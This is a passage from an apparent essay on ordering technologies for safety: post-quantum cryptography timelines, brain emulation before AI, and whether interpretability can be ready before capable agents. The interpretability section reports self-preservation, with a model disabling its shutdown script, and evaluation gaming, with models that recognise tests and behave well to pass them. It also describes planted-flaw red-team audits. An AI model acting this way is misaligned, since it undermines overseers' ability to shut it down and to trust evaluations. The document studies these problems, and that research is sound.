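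This assumes that modules get cheaper because more of them are made. Sandberg lists several reasons why they might, including practice, standard parts and more specialised production. But lower prices also increase sales, and therefore production, so a subsidy may bring less progress than the formula suggests. Safety was also only part of the motive. Early interest in solar power may have come mainly from fear of running out of fossil fuels, with pollution and climate change becoming important later.

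Solar power arrived long after coal, but it can still do a lot of good because climate damage builds up over time, so burning less coal helps whenever it happens. Sandberg and his co-authors argue more generally that changing the timing of technologies can be useful even after a harmful one has spread widely. Acting that late is of little use, however, if the harm could be sudden and irreversible.

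Cheap solar power has another advantage over most safeguards because people buy it to save money. Nielsen argues that markets are good at supplying safety when customers suffer from an obvious danger. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and after three crashed in the first year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed or hard to measure, or when it falls on other people. Safeguards against such harm need buyers who aren't acting only in their own interest.

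### Replacing cryptography before quantum computers arrive

Cryptography is closer to what people want for AI, because work on the defence began well before the danger existed. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful amount of time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the most widely used of these problems. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, which researchers expect to be too hard for quantum computers as well.

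Sandberg calls quantum-resistant encryption a clear example of differential technology development, and it meets his conditions unusually well. It directly counters the threat, and mathematicians can try to break it without waiting for a quantum computer. Improving it also does very little to advance quantum computing, so there is hardly any technology coupling.

NIST, the American standards agency, published its first main post-quantum standards in 2024. Nobody then had a quantum computer that could break the older encryption methods, so the defence came before the attack. Adoption is taking much longer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives most of the dates below, and Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) give their own dates.

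| Organisation | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | All new purchases use quantum-resistant methods | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 (previously several years away) |
| Google | Moves its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal government | Completes the change | 2030 (previously 2035) |

New encryption has to be in use well before the old encryption can be broken, because an enemy can record a message now and read it later. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to do this. Suppose a message has to stay secret for 15 years, and somebody will be able to break the old encryption in 2045. The sender must switch to the new encryption by 2030. If switching takes six years, the work has to begin by 2024. If a discovery brings the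 break forward to 2037, the sender should have switched by 2022, before the new standards existed.

### What the discoveries of late 2026 changed

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that one of its AI models had found in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto reports that the results didn't break either standard in practice, but that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run.

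Two days later, American officials announced that AI companies had privately told them about weaknesses in some of the cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. Early coverage conflated the two. Otto presented the officials' warning as a response to the lattice papers, while Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warned readers to keep them separate.

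The weaknesses in the old methods give planners a reason to leave them sooner. The lattice results are a milder reason to avoid depending on any one replacement, and to build systems in which engineers can change the cryptography again. Neither discovery created an emergency. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, still advised businesses to move quickly.

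The discoveries changed the official timetable less than the alarm might suggest. An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Google's date and the January purchasing rule were also in place. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up immediately, and eight technology companies supported the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI made the clearest change, moving their own migrations forward by several years, and they intend to finish migrating their critical systems first.

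Planners had been preparing for quantum computers, but the new reason to hurry came from AI. The standards they chose as a defence still work against the newly found weaknesses because they depend on different mathematics. That was partly luck, since nobody chose the standards with these weaknesses in mind.

In July 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was in the middle of changing its cryptography and still considering new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Twenty years earlier, there would have been no standard replacements to move to, and if AI had gained this ability twenty years later, everyone might already have depended on replacements that no capable AI had ever tried to break. HAWK, a candidate for a future standard, has already benefited from being tested by AI. *Some notes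 about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes a successful attack on a weakened version of it, and a flaw is much easier to deal with before anyone depends on the method. Green's optimism rests on the assumption that AI won't undermine all the hard problems that cryptography could use.

Attackers can use the same skill, so whether AI codebreaking is protective depends on who has it first and how they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. This is close to the policy of giving defenders priority, though the companies point out that laboratories outside the US are also doing research.

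### Inventing a defence and deploying it

A fairly small number of researchers and one standards agency produced the new cryptography, but almost everyone who runs a computer system has to deploy it. An encrypted connection is protected only if both ends use the new method, so if 60% of systems have switched and systems connect at random, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of connections are protected. One willing funder can therefore be enough to get such a technology invented but not to get it deployed, because one willing user protects very little.

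Even making a safeguard mandatory may not ensure that people use it properly. The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, introduced in the 1960s, were mandatory, but Sandberg notes that many in the armed forces resented them and took years to adopt them. The codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

A shared date could help more with deployment than with invention, because each organisation has more reason to change when the others it connects to are changing too. The chip roadmap's dates worked similarly for suppliers. But chipmakers had something to sell once the new machines they needed arrived, whereas a company that replaces its encryption usually has nothing new to show its customers. This may be why the federal deadline is mandatory, while nothing in the chip roadmap was.

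Late deployment can also be hard to undo. The NSA warns that some devices have cryptography in their hardware or basic software that may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. An agency that buys such a device with the old methods may have to replace it entirely to be safe. For these devices, the rule on new purchases from January 2027 matters more than the 2030 deadline.

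## Whether brain emulation could come before advanced AI

Whole brain emulation is harder to classify as protective than the new encryption standards, because emulated people could themselves be powerful and dangerous. Bostrom weighed the case for developing emulation before AI in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he considered three possible benefits and had doubts about all of them.

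Emulations might be easier to predict than AI, since people have long experience with human minds. But that experience is a poor guide to an emulation that has been modified, for instance to make it cleverer. Engineers could also design an AI from the start to be easy to understand.

Emulations might also inherit human values, but Bostrom worried that a copy could be accurate enough to do a job without keeping the original person's values. An employer would soon notice if an emulated accountant couldn't add, but might not notice if it had stopped caring about other people. Human nature is also a questionable model to copy, since people are often unkind.

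Finally, a transition to emulations might be slower than one to AI. Emulations might need so much computing power that nobody could suddenly run many of them, and they would be faster or more numerous people rather than a superior kind of mind. A slower transition would give everyone more time to respond, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom thought was bad.

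### The second transition

People with emulations would probably still build AI, so putting emulation first means going through two dangerous transitions. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first one safer, but he was unsure whether it would lower the combined risk of both. The second could be safer than going straight to AI because emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the AI would have less of an advantage over whoever had to control it. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to build AI without much interference from rivals.

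Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the transition to emulations carries 10%. (All the risks here are invented.) If the later transition to AI has a risk *s*, the total risk of putting emulation first is

1 − 0.9(1 − *s*),

which is below 20% only if *s* is below about 11%. Emulations would have to nearly halve the risk of building AI just to make up for the risk they add.

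### What partial success might produce

Bostrom's other main concern was technology coupling. Research on emulation could teach AI developers enough about the brain to build brain-inspired AI before anyone could copy a whole brain. Such an AI would use some of the brain's methods but wouldn't have any particular person's values, and Bostrom thought it would probably be worse than ordinary AI.

In the same example, suppose that emulations reduce the risk of the second transition to 5%, for a total of 14.5%, and that brain-inspired AI has a risk of 30%. If a push for emulation changes what arrives first, it produces brain-inspired AI with probability *q* and emulation otherwise. The risk is then

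0.3*q* + 0.145(1 − *q*),

which is more than 20% if *q* is above about 0.35. A push for emulation can therefore do harm even if emulation itself is clearly the safer technology.

Some critics go further and argue that emulation research does net harm by default. Researchers will learn to reproduce some parts of the brain years before others, and AI companies have far more people and money to exploit the results. An accurate model of how neurons learn could help AI developers long before anyone could use it to reproduce a person. Researchers may also be tempted to fill the gaps in an emulation with machine learning, which might make it more capable without making it more like the person.

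Researchers might avoid helping AI developers by mapping the brain's wiring without working out its learning rules. But an emulation that can't learn can't form lasting memories, and might resemble the original person for only a minute or so. A single secret project might also avoid helping AI developers, but it would have to keep many specialists quiet for years. Defenders of pursuing emulation first can also point out that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but critics answer that neuroscience hasn't yet had much worth borrowing.

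Promoters of emulation present this spillover as a benefit. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists AI among the applications for partial results. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary for potential funders, mentions reverse-engineering "evolution's solutions to hard computational problems". The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists speaks of discovering the brain's core algorithm. Premise 4, that researchers can advance the protective capability without bringing the dangerous one closer, therefore looks weak here. But the harm may be smaller than it seemed in 2014, because AI developers have since made great progress without data from brains.

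Bostrom's case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that people will learn to control AI and worries less about brain-inspired AI, the second transition and rival powers. It is also stronger if it is better for superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late, and if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time. The last condition is the easiest to check. If emulation is decades behind AI, promoting it won't change which arrives first, but may still help AI developers.

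### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007, a group of specialists met in Oxford for two days to discuss what brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) developed the results into *Whole Brain Emulation*, which they called a first draft of a roadmap. By their definition, an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causes and effects at some suitable level of detail, whereas a simulation may produce the right behaviour through different internal processes.

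Brain emulation requires three capabilities. Researchers have to scan a preserved brain, which in practice means cutting it into very thin slices and imaging them finely enough to see synapses, the connections between neurons. Software then has to interpret the images by tracing each cell, finding its synapses and estimating how they behave. Finally, a computer has to simulate the reconstructed brain, together with a body and surroundings.

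Nobody knew how much detail a brain emulation would need. The roadmap describes 11 levels, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics, and most of the workshop's participants expected the necessary level to be between 4 and 6. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for each level and extended past trends to predict when a million dollars would buy it. The table gives two dates for each level, one for each of two trends: computing power per dollar had grown tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

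| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Date on the slower trend | Date on the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every neuron, its connections and when it fires | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also the voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of important chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

A project with a billion dollars could buy a thousand times as much computing power, which would bring the dates forward by about 19 years on the slower trend and 11 on the faster one. The date for level 5 would then be 2049 even on the slower trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 was detailed enough.

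These dates are for computing alone, which was the easiest part to forecast because demand from games and other mass markets was already funding faster computers. Research grants supported microscopy and image processing, but hardly anyone outside emulation needed to handle huge numbers of tissue blocks or work out from an image how a neuron behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom thought these last two tasks needed the most support and were the hardest to forecast.

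Even the computing dates were optimistic. In 2024, five years after the earlier date for level 4, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, ran at roughly 1/120 of real speed. It used 14,000 processors, worth far more than a million dollars.

### Sandberg's simulation of arrival dates

Six years after the roadmap, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include the other requirements. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it randomly chose the level of detail, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future trend in computing, and a date within 30 years when serious work on scanning would start. It then randomly chose how long scanning and neuroscience would each take after that date. Emulation arrived when the last requirement was ready.

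If emulation arrived at all, it had an even chance of arriving by 2064. A quarter of the dates were before 2053 and a quarter were after 2080. The chance of success before 2040 was 2.4%. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of the futures, computers never became powerful enough.

Sandberg recommends treating these results with great caution, since most of the inputs were his own guesses. The results also depend on which history of computer performance he used. With a different one, the median moved only five years, to 2059, but neuroscience became the most common bottleneck at 51% and computing fell to 32%. A planner using the model to decide what to fund would have favored computing under the first version and neuroscience under the second.

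The simulation also casts doubt on a slow transition to emulations. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, people will see emulations of small animals well before human ones, and the first human emulations will be expensive. But if the last requirement is a discovery in neuroscience, and computers have been powerful enough for years, somebody may be able to run an enormous number of emulations almost immediately.

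In 2014, brain emulation still seemed to have a chance of arriving before advanced AI. The median forecast in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey was that machines would outdo people at every task by about 2061, three years before Sandberg's median date for emulation. The middle half of Sandberg's dates covered 27 years, so these forecasts gave almost no indication of which would come first. AI has since reached several of the survey's milestones earlier than forecast.

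### What researchers can map, record and simulate

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) examines progress in five species since the 2008 roadmap. This table's wiring column covers maps detailed enough to show synapses.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring | Activity recorded at once | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten maps | About half the neurons | Crawling and basic sensing |
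| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole female brain; male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
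| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons |

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and the human sample contains only 104 fully checked neurons. The worm is probably the most discouraging case. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to *attempting* to emulate an invertebrate, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated a worm. When researchers stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs, the signals often didn't travel as the wiring suggested. Some signals pass through chemicals released outside the synapses, which a wiring map doesn't show.

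The summary for funders concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the most likely obstacles to be computing power and funding for scanning facilities, but their main uncertainties included whether anyone could deduce a neuron's function from a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues now treat recording a living brain as a separate requirement. Like the chip roadmap's drafters, Sandberg and Bostrom identified the difficulties better than they predicted when they would be solved.

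### How far scanning is from a human brain

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points at a resolution of 10 nm in each direction. The fastest electron microscopes record about 200 million points a second, so one machine working without a break can scan

200 million × 31.6 million seconds ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 6.3 mm³

in a year. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million mm³. One microscope would therefore need around 220,000 years, and finishing in ten years would take 22,000 microscopes. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see small structures, may eventually be much cheaper.

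The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one, which would require costs of about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human.

The fall from $16,500 to $100 took about 39 years, so the cost halved every 5.3 years on average. At that pace it would reach $1.16 around 2059. The summary's chart shows the cost approaching $1 by 2030, which would require it to halve about every nine months. Such a rapid fall is less far-fetched now that AI does much of the tracing people once did by hand. However, mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than a young fish's, so $100 is probably too low a starting point for a human brain.

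An emulation also requires more than a map. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, has separately estimated that the first convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These estimates are optimistic and depend on first succeeding with a smaller brain, and Schons says the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years.

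### The digital fly and other results from 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, demonstrated a simulated fly with a brain based on the wiring of a real one. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how it works. Signals from simulated senses enter a network of 139,255 very simple model neurons, and the network's output moves a simulated body. The fly walks, grooms itself and looks for food, although nobody trained it to do so.

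Eon reported 91% accuracy, but only for a handful of behaviours. The company also had no scan of the fly's body, so its researchers had to infer how the brain's commands should move the limbs. The connections between the model neurons never change, so the fly can't learn. That leaves it far short of the 2008 roadmap's milestone for invertebrates, which was an emulation with learning, preferably of an animal trained before the scan so that researchers could check whether the copy remembered its training.

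In September researchers published the full map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which the 2025 report had already counted. According to Nexithon Technologies, checking the map's 166,700 neurons took 44 person-years. At the same rate, checking a map of a human brain would take about 23 million person-years, so software will have to do nearly all of the checking.

Funding is still modest. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers a project to make brain mapping available to more biologists. Its budget is about one five-thousandth of the $100 billion needed for a human map. Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain in November, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes it as an AI model that will learn from about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100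 people. Such imaging can't distinguish individual neurons. The model could predict brain activity very well and still be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

### What the roadmap achieved without an industry

Sandberg and Bostrom gave the field a vocabulary and a list of problems, and the 2025 report still uses their definition of emulation. Evidence that they changed anyone's schedule is much harder to find. Neuroscientists had their own reasons for mapping brains, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

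Unlike a supplier to the chip industry, a laboratory that improves the slicing of brain tissue has no customer waiting for the finished product. The roadmap expresses the hope that large companies will invest once success looks likely, but acknowledges that this might happen only after others have solved the fundamental problems.

A successful insect emulation could attract some of that money. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that an emulation with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. Its main value would be to show how much detail an emulation needs, which has been an open question since the 2007 workshop.

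### Whether AI tools could close the gap

AI is already speeding up parts of brain emulation research. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recent methods reduce the most important tracing errors at least tenfold and can compress the images up to 128-fold. Better AI could also design experiments and find simpler models of neurons.

Advanced AI would have more trouble speeding up the physical steps. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. Preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks, and the method would have to work on a mouse before anyone could responsibly destroy a human brain to scan it. Even with superhuman AI and billions of dollars of equipment, a human emulation might take six months if everything went well and more than a year otherwise. Advanced AI could therefore make emulation arrive much sooner, but emulation would still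 come after advanced AI.

Brain emulations that arrived after advanced AI might have little influence on the transition to it. The 2008 roadmap estimates that a level 4 model of a human brain needs 8,000 terabytes of memory. A recent AI chip holds up to 288 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 28,000 chips. Even at $2 per chip per hour, running it would cost $56,000 an hour, hundreds of times as much as hiring a human expert. An AI that could do the same work would almost certainly be cheaper. Emulations would then be useful only for work that specifically required a human mind, such as advising on human values, which living people can already do.

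Emulation could still matter if governments stopped AI development for long enough to finish an emulation. The plan then depends on premise 5, that developers will wait or somebody can make them wait. Without such a pause, AI tools could help emulation arrive first only if they transformed neuroscience while remaining less advanced than the AI that emulation is supposed to precede. OpenAI's target date for its automated AI researcher is roughly 20 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

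## Whether interpretability can be ready before highly capable agents

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over people who try to emulate brains. A developer can record every number inside an AI model as it runs and change any of them to see what happens, which nobody can do with a whole brain. Working out what the numbers mean is the difficult part. Partial success is also safer in interpretability than in brain emulation, where it might produce brain-inspired AI. An inspection method still finds some problems before it is complete.

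### What "ready" would mean

Interpretability is ready for a generation of agents if developers can use it to test an agent for hidden harmful aims before the agent starts work. They also need to know how often the test misses a harmful aim and how often it reports one that doesn't exist.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new model has a 10% chance of having a harmful aim that tests of its behaviour have missed. An interpretability test catches 90% of such models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The chance that a model which passes has a harmful aim is then

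0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

If the test catches only half of the harmful models, a model that passes has a 5.5% chance of being harmful. Few people would call that test ready, but it still nearly halves the risk from a model that passes.

False alarms also matter, because a developer who has held back several harmless products may start to ignore warnings. Even with the better test, a third of the flagged models would be harmless. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour that seemed to show a harmful aim. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown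 took priority over everything else, it always complied.

Measuring the error rate is hard because testers need models whose hidden aims they already know, which in practice means planting the aims themselves. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of planted aims, they would need it to catch about 300 in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Even then, planted aims may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, and a result for this year's models may not hold for next year's.

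*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, by a researcher who once believed otherwise, argues that interpretability isn't a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. That is a good reason not to depend on it alone, but it can still be useful alongside other methods. If two methods each catch half of the harmful models and their errors are independent, together they catch 75%.

### Dated goals at OpenAI and Anthropic

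In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to solve alignment for superintelligence and set a deadline for doing so. Alignment, a broader problem than interpretability, means making an AI system's aims match what its developers intend. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

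Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power, despite its four-year deadline. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team with three of the four years left.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He doesn't quantify "reliably" or "most", so people could easily disagree about whether the company has met the goal. He bet that something closer to a full diagnostic scan, which he calls an "MRI for AI", would take five to ten years from April 2025. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, the scan would come between just over two and about nine years after it.

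Amodei suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use some of that time to wait for interpretability. By his dates, even the full lead would fall just short of the smallest gap between the arrival of highly capable AI and interpretability being ready. He thinks partial progress would still help, though, because each advance in interpretability lets developers find more problems.

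In February 2026 Anthropic set a more specific goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety targets. By 1 October, interpretability was to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to the company's checks on new models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports high confidence in the other parts of these checks but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts. One reason was that applying the tools to a new model might take longer than the release schedule allowed.

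Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its checks and that all its recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, included interpretability evidence. But it had tested its safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It wanted more time to consider which alignment goals were most effective, and it didn't set a new date. Anthropic seems to have partly met the goal, but without an error rate it is hard to say how close that brought interpretability to being ready.

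### The retreat from full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which would mean explaining how every part contributes to what the model does. It now works on narrower problems relevant to safety and measures whether its methods help. Neel Nanda, a member of the team and one of the field's founders, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead.

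Much of the disappointment was with sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. Many features correspond to ideas that people recognise. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean researchers had found about 3% at most.

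Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. They judged progress by how closely the features reproduced the model's original activity, but later concluded that they had learned little from this about whether the features were useful. They had expected detectors built from features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they generally didn't. Sparse autoencoders remained good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

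Some critics replied that great discoveries rarely come from projects chosen for their expected usefulness, and that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be right and want part of the field to continue with open-ended research, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved from trying to understand models fully to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models are becoming harder to oversee by reading their written reasoning, so other ways of inspecting them are more urgent. The team also has actual misbehaviour to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. At least one of OpenAI's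 interpretability researchers has defended the more ambitious approach, in a personal capacity.

These changes make partial readiness more likely to come in time, but somewhat reduce the chance of ever reaching full readiness. If a danger is two years away, a rough test that works next year is more useful than a complete theory in six years. But a rough test may stop working when developers change how they build models, and researchers who don't know why it worked may not notice.

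### Three attempts to find hidden problems

Anthropic's 2025 checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were probably interpretability's clearest practical success. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team identified a pattern of internal activity that went with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model worked. The measured rate then rose to about 8%.

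Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler method of subtracting the pattern. The 8% figure is also not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate on those tests could have been higher, but interfering with a model's activity can also change its behaviour in other ways. The researchers showed that a score of zero was wrong but could not determine the correct score.

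Amodei describes another experiment, in which a "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task. Several "blue teams" then tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is close to the test that readiness requires, because the organisers knew the right answer. But a handful of teams investigating one model can't establish an error rate. The blue teams also knew the model had a flaw, whereas a developer checking a new product doesn't know whether there is one.

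In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to translate a model's internal activity directly into English. They train two copies of the model, one to describe a piece of internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the relevant information.

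Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers also gave the method to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true explanations, so the two copies could in principle come to use words in a way that a human reader would misunderstand. On three Claude models, the explanations did become more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods, and a developer would need to do the same before relying on an explanation for an important decision.

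### The pace of agents

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same comparison.

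The skills these freelance projects require, such as planning a long job and recovering from mistakes, are also skills that an agent with a harmful aim would need. An agent that does freelance work well isn't necessarily dangerous, though, and this one still failed on more than half of the projects. In the same 13 months, both of the interpretability teams that announced new priorities moved away from trying to understand models completely.

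Developers may therefore be relying more on agents' weaknesses than on their own safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout their behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that Anthropic would probably stop several kinds of catastrophic harm in time.

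METR's reviewers agreed in October that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report, so they may have missed evidence in either direction. If they are right that the models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, that reason weakens as agents improve.

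### How much speed or delay the order requires

Suppose that a sufficiently reliable inspection method is six years away at the present pace and the dangerous agents are two years away. (These dates are invented, but they are in the range of Amodei's.) If researchers work *s* times as fast on the method and developers hold the agents back for *w* years, the two arrive together when

6/*s* = 2 + *w*.

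| Pace of work on the safeguard | Delay to the dangerous capability |
|---|---|
| Present pace | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2 years |
| Twice as fast | 1 year |
| Three times as fast | None |

Anything more than this would make interpretability ready before highly capable agents. The first increases in research speed save the most time, since working 1.5 times as fast saves two years of waiting, while going from double to triple speed saves only one. Combining faster research with some delay is therefore likely to be easier than relying on either alone, although the delays AI companies have announced so far last weeks rather than years.

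Tripling the number of researchers wouldn't triple the pace, because new hires would need training and researchers would sometimes duplicate each other's work. If each doubling of staff makes the work 1.5 times as fast, tripling the pace takes about 6.5 times as many researchers. According to Wiblin, the number of people working on mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a model's internal mechanisms, has grown from a handful to hundreds in five years. Two leading teams scaled back their aims after this growth. More researchers would help, but given these dates, hiring alone looks unlikely to make interpretability ready before highly capable agents.

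### When AI does the research on both sides

AI may speed up interpretability research far more than hiring could, but it can also speed up work on highly capable agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of it.

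If only the work on agents doubles in speed, the agents in the example arrive in one year, and work on the safeguard has to go six times as fast to be ready by then. The table shows other possibilities.

| AI speeds up the safeguard by | AI speeds up the danger by | Safeguard arrives in | Danger arrives in | Delay still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years |
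| 10 times | 10 times | 0.6 years | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 times | 10 times | 3 years | 0.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.6 years | 1 year | None |

Without a delay, the safeguard comes first only if AI speeds it up more than three times as much as it speeds up the danger. An equal speed-up never changes the order, though it does make a delay more productive. If AI speeds up both tenfold, a five-month delay allows as much safety research as a four-year delay would have without the speed-up, provided safety researchers can keep using the AI during the delay. But the danger would then be only about ten weeks away, leaving very little time to arrange one.

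Developers can also change the order by moving AI effort between capabilities research and safety research. The safety tax is the share of effort that must go to safety to keep a technology safe. Suppose that, with equal effort on both, a safeguard would take three times as long to develop as the dangerous capability. The safeguard then needs three times as much effort for both to finish together, so the tax is 75%. If AI is twice as good at capabilities research as at safety research, the safeguard needs six times as much effort and the tax rises to about 86%. If AI is instead twice as good at safety research, the tax falls to 60%.

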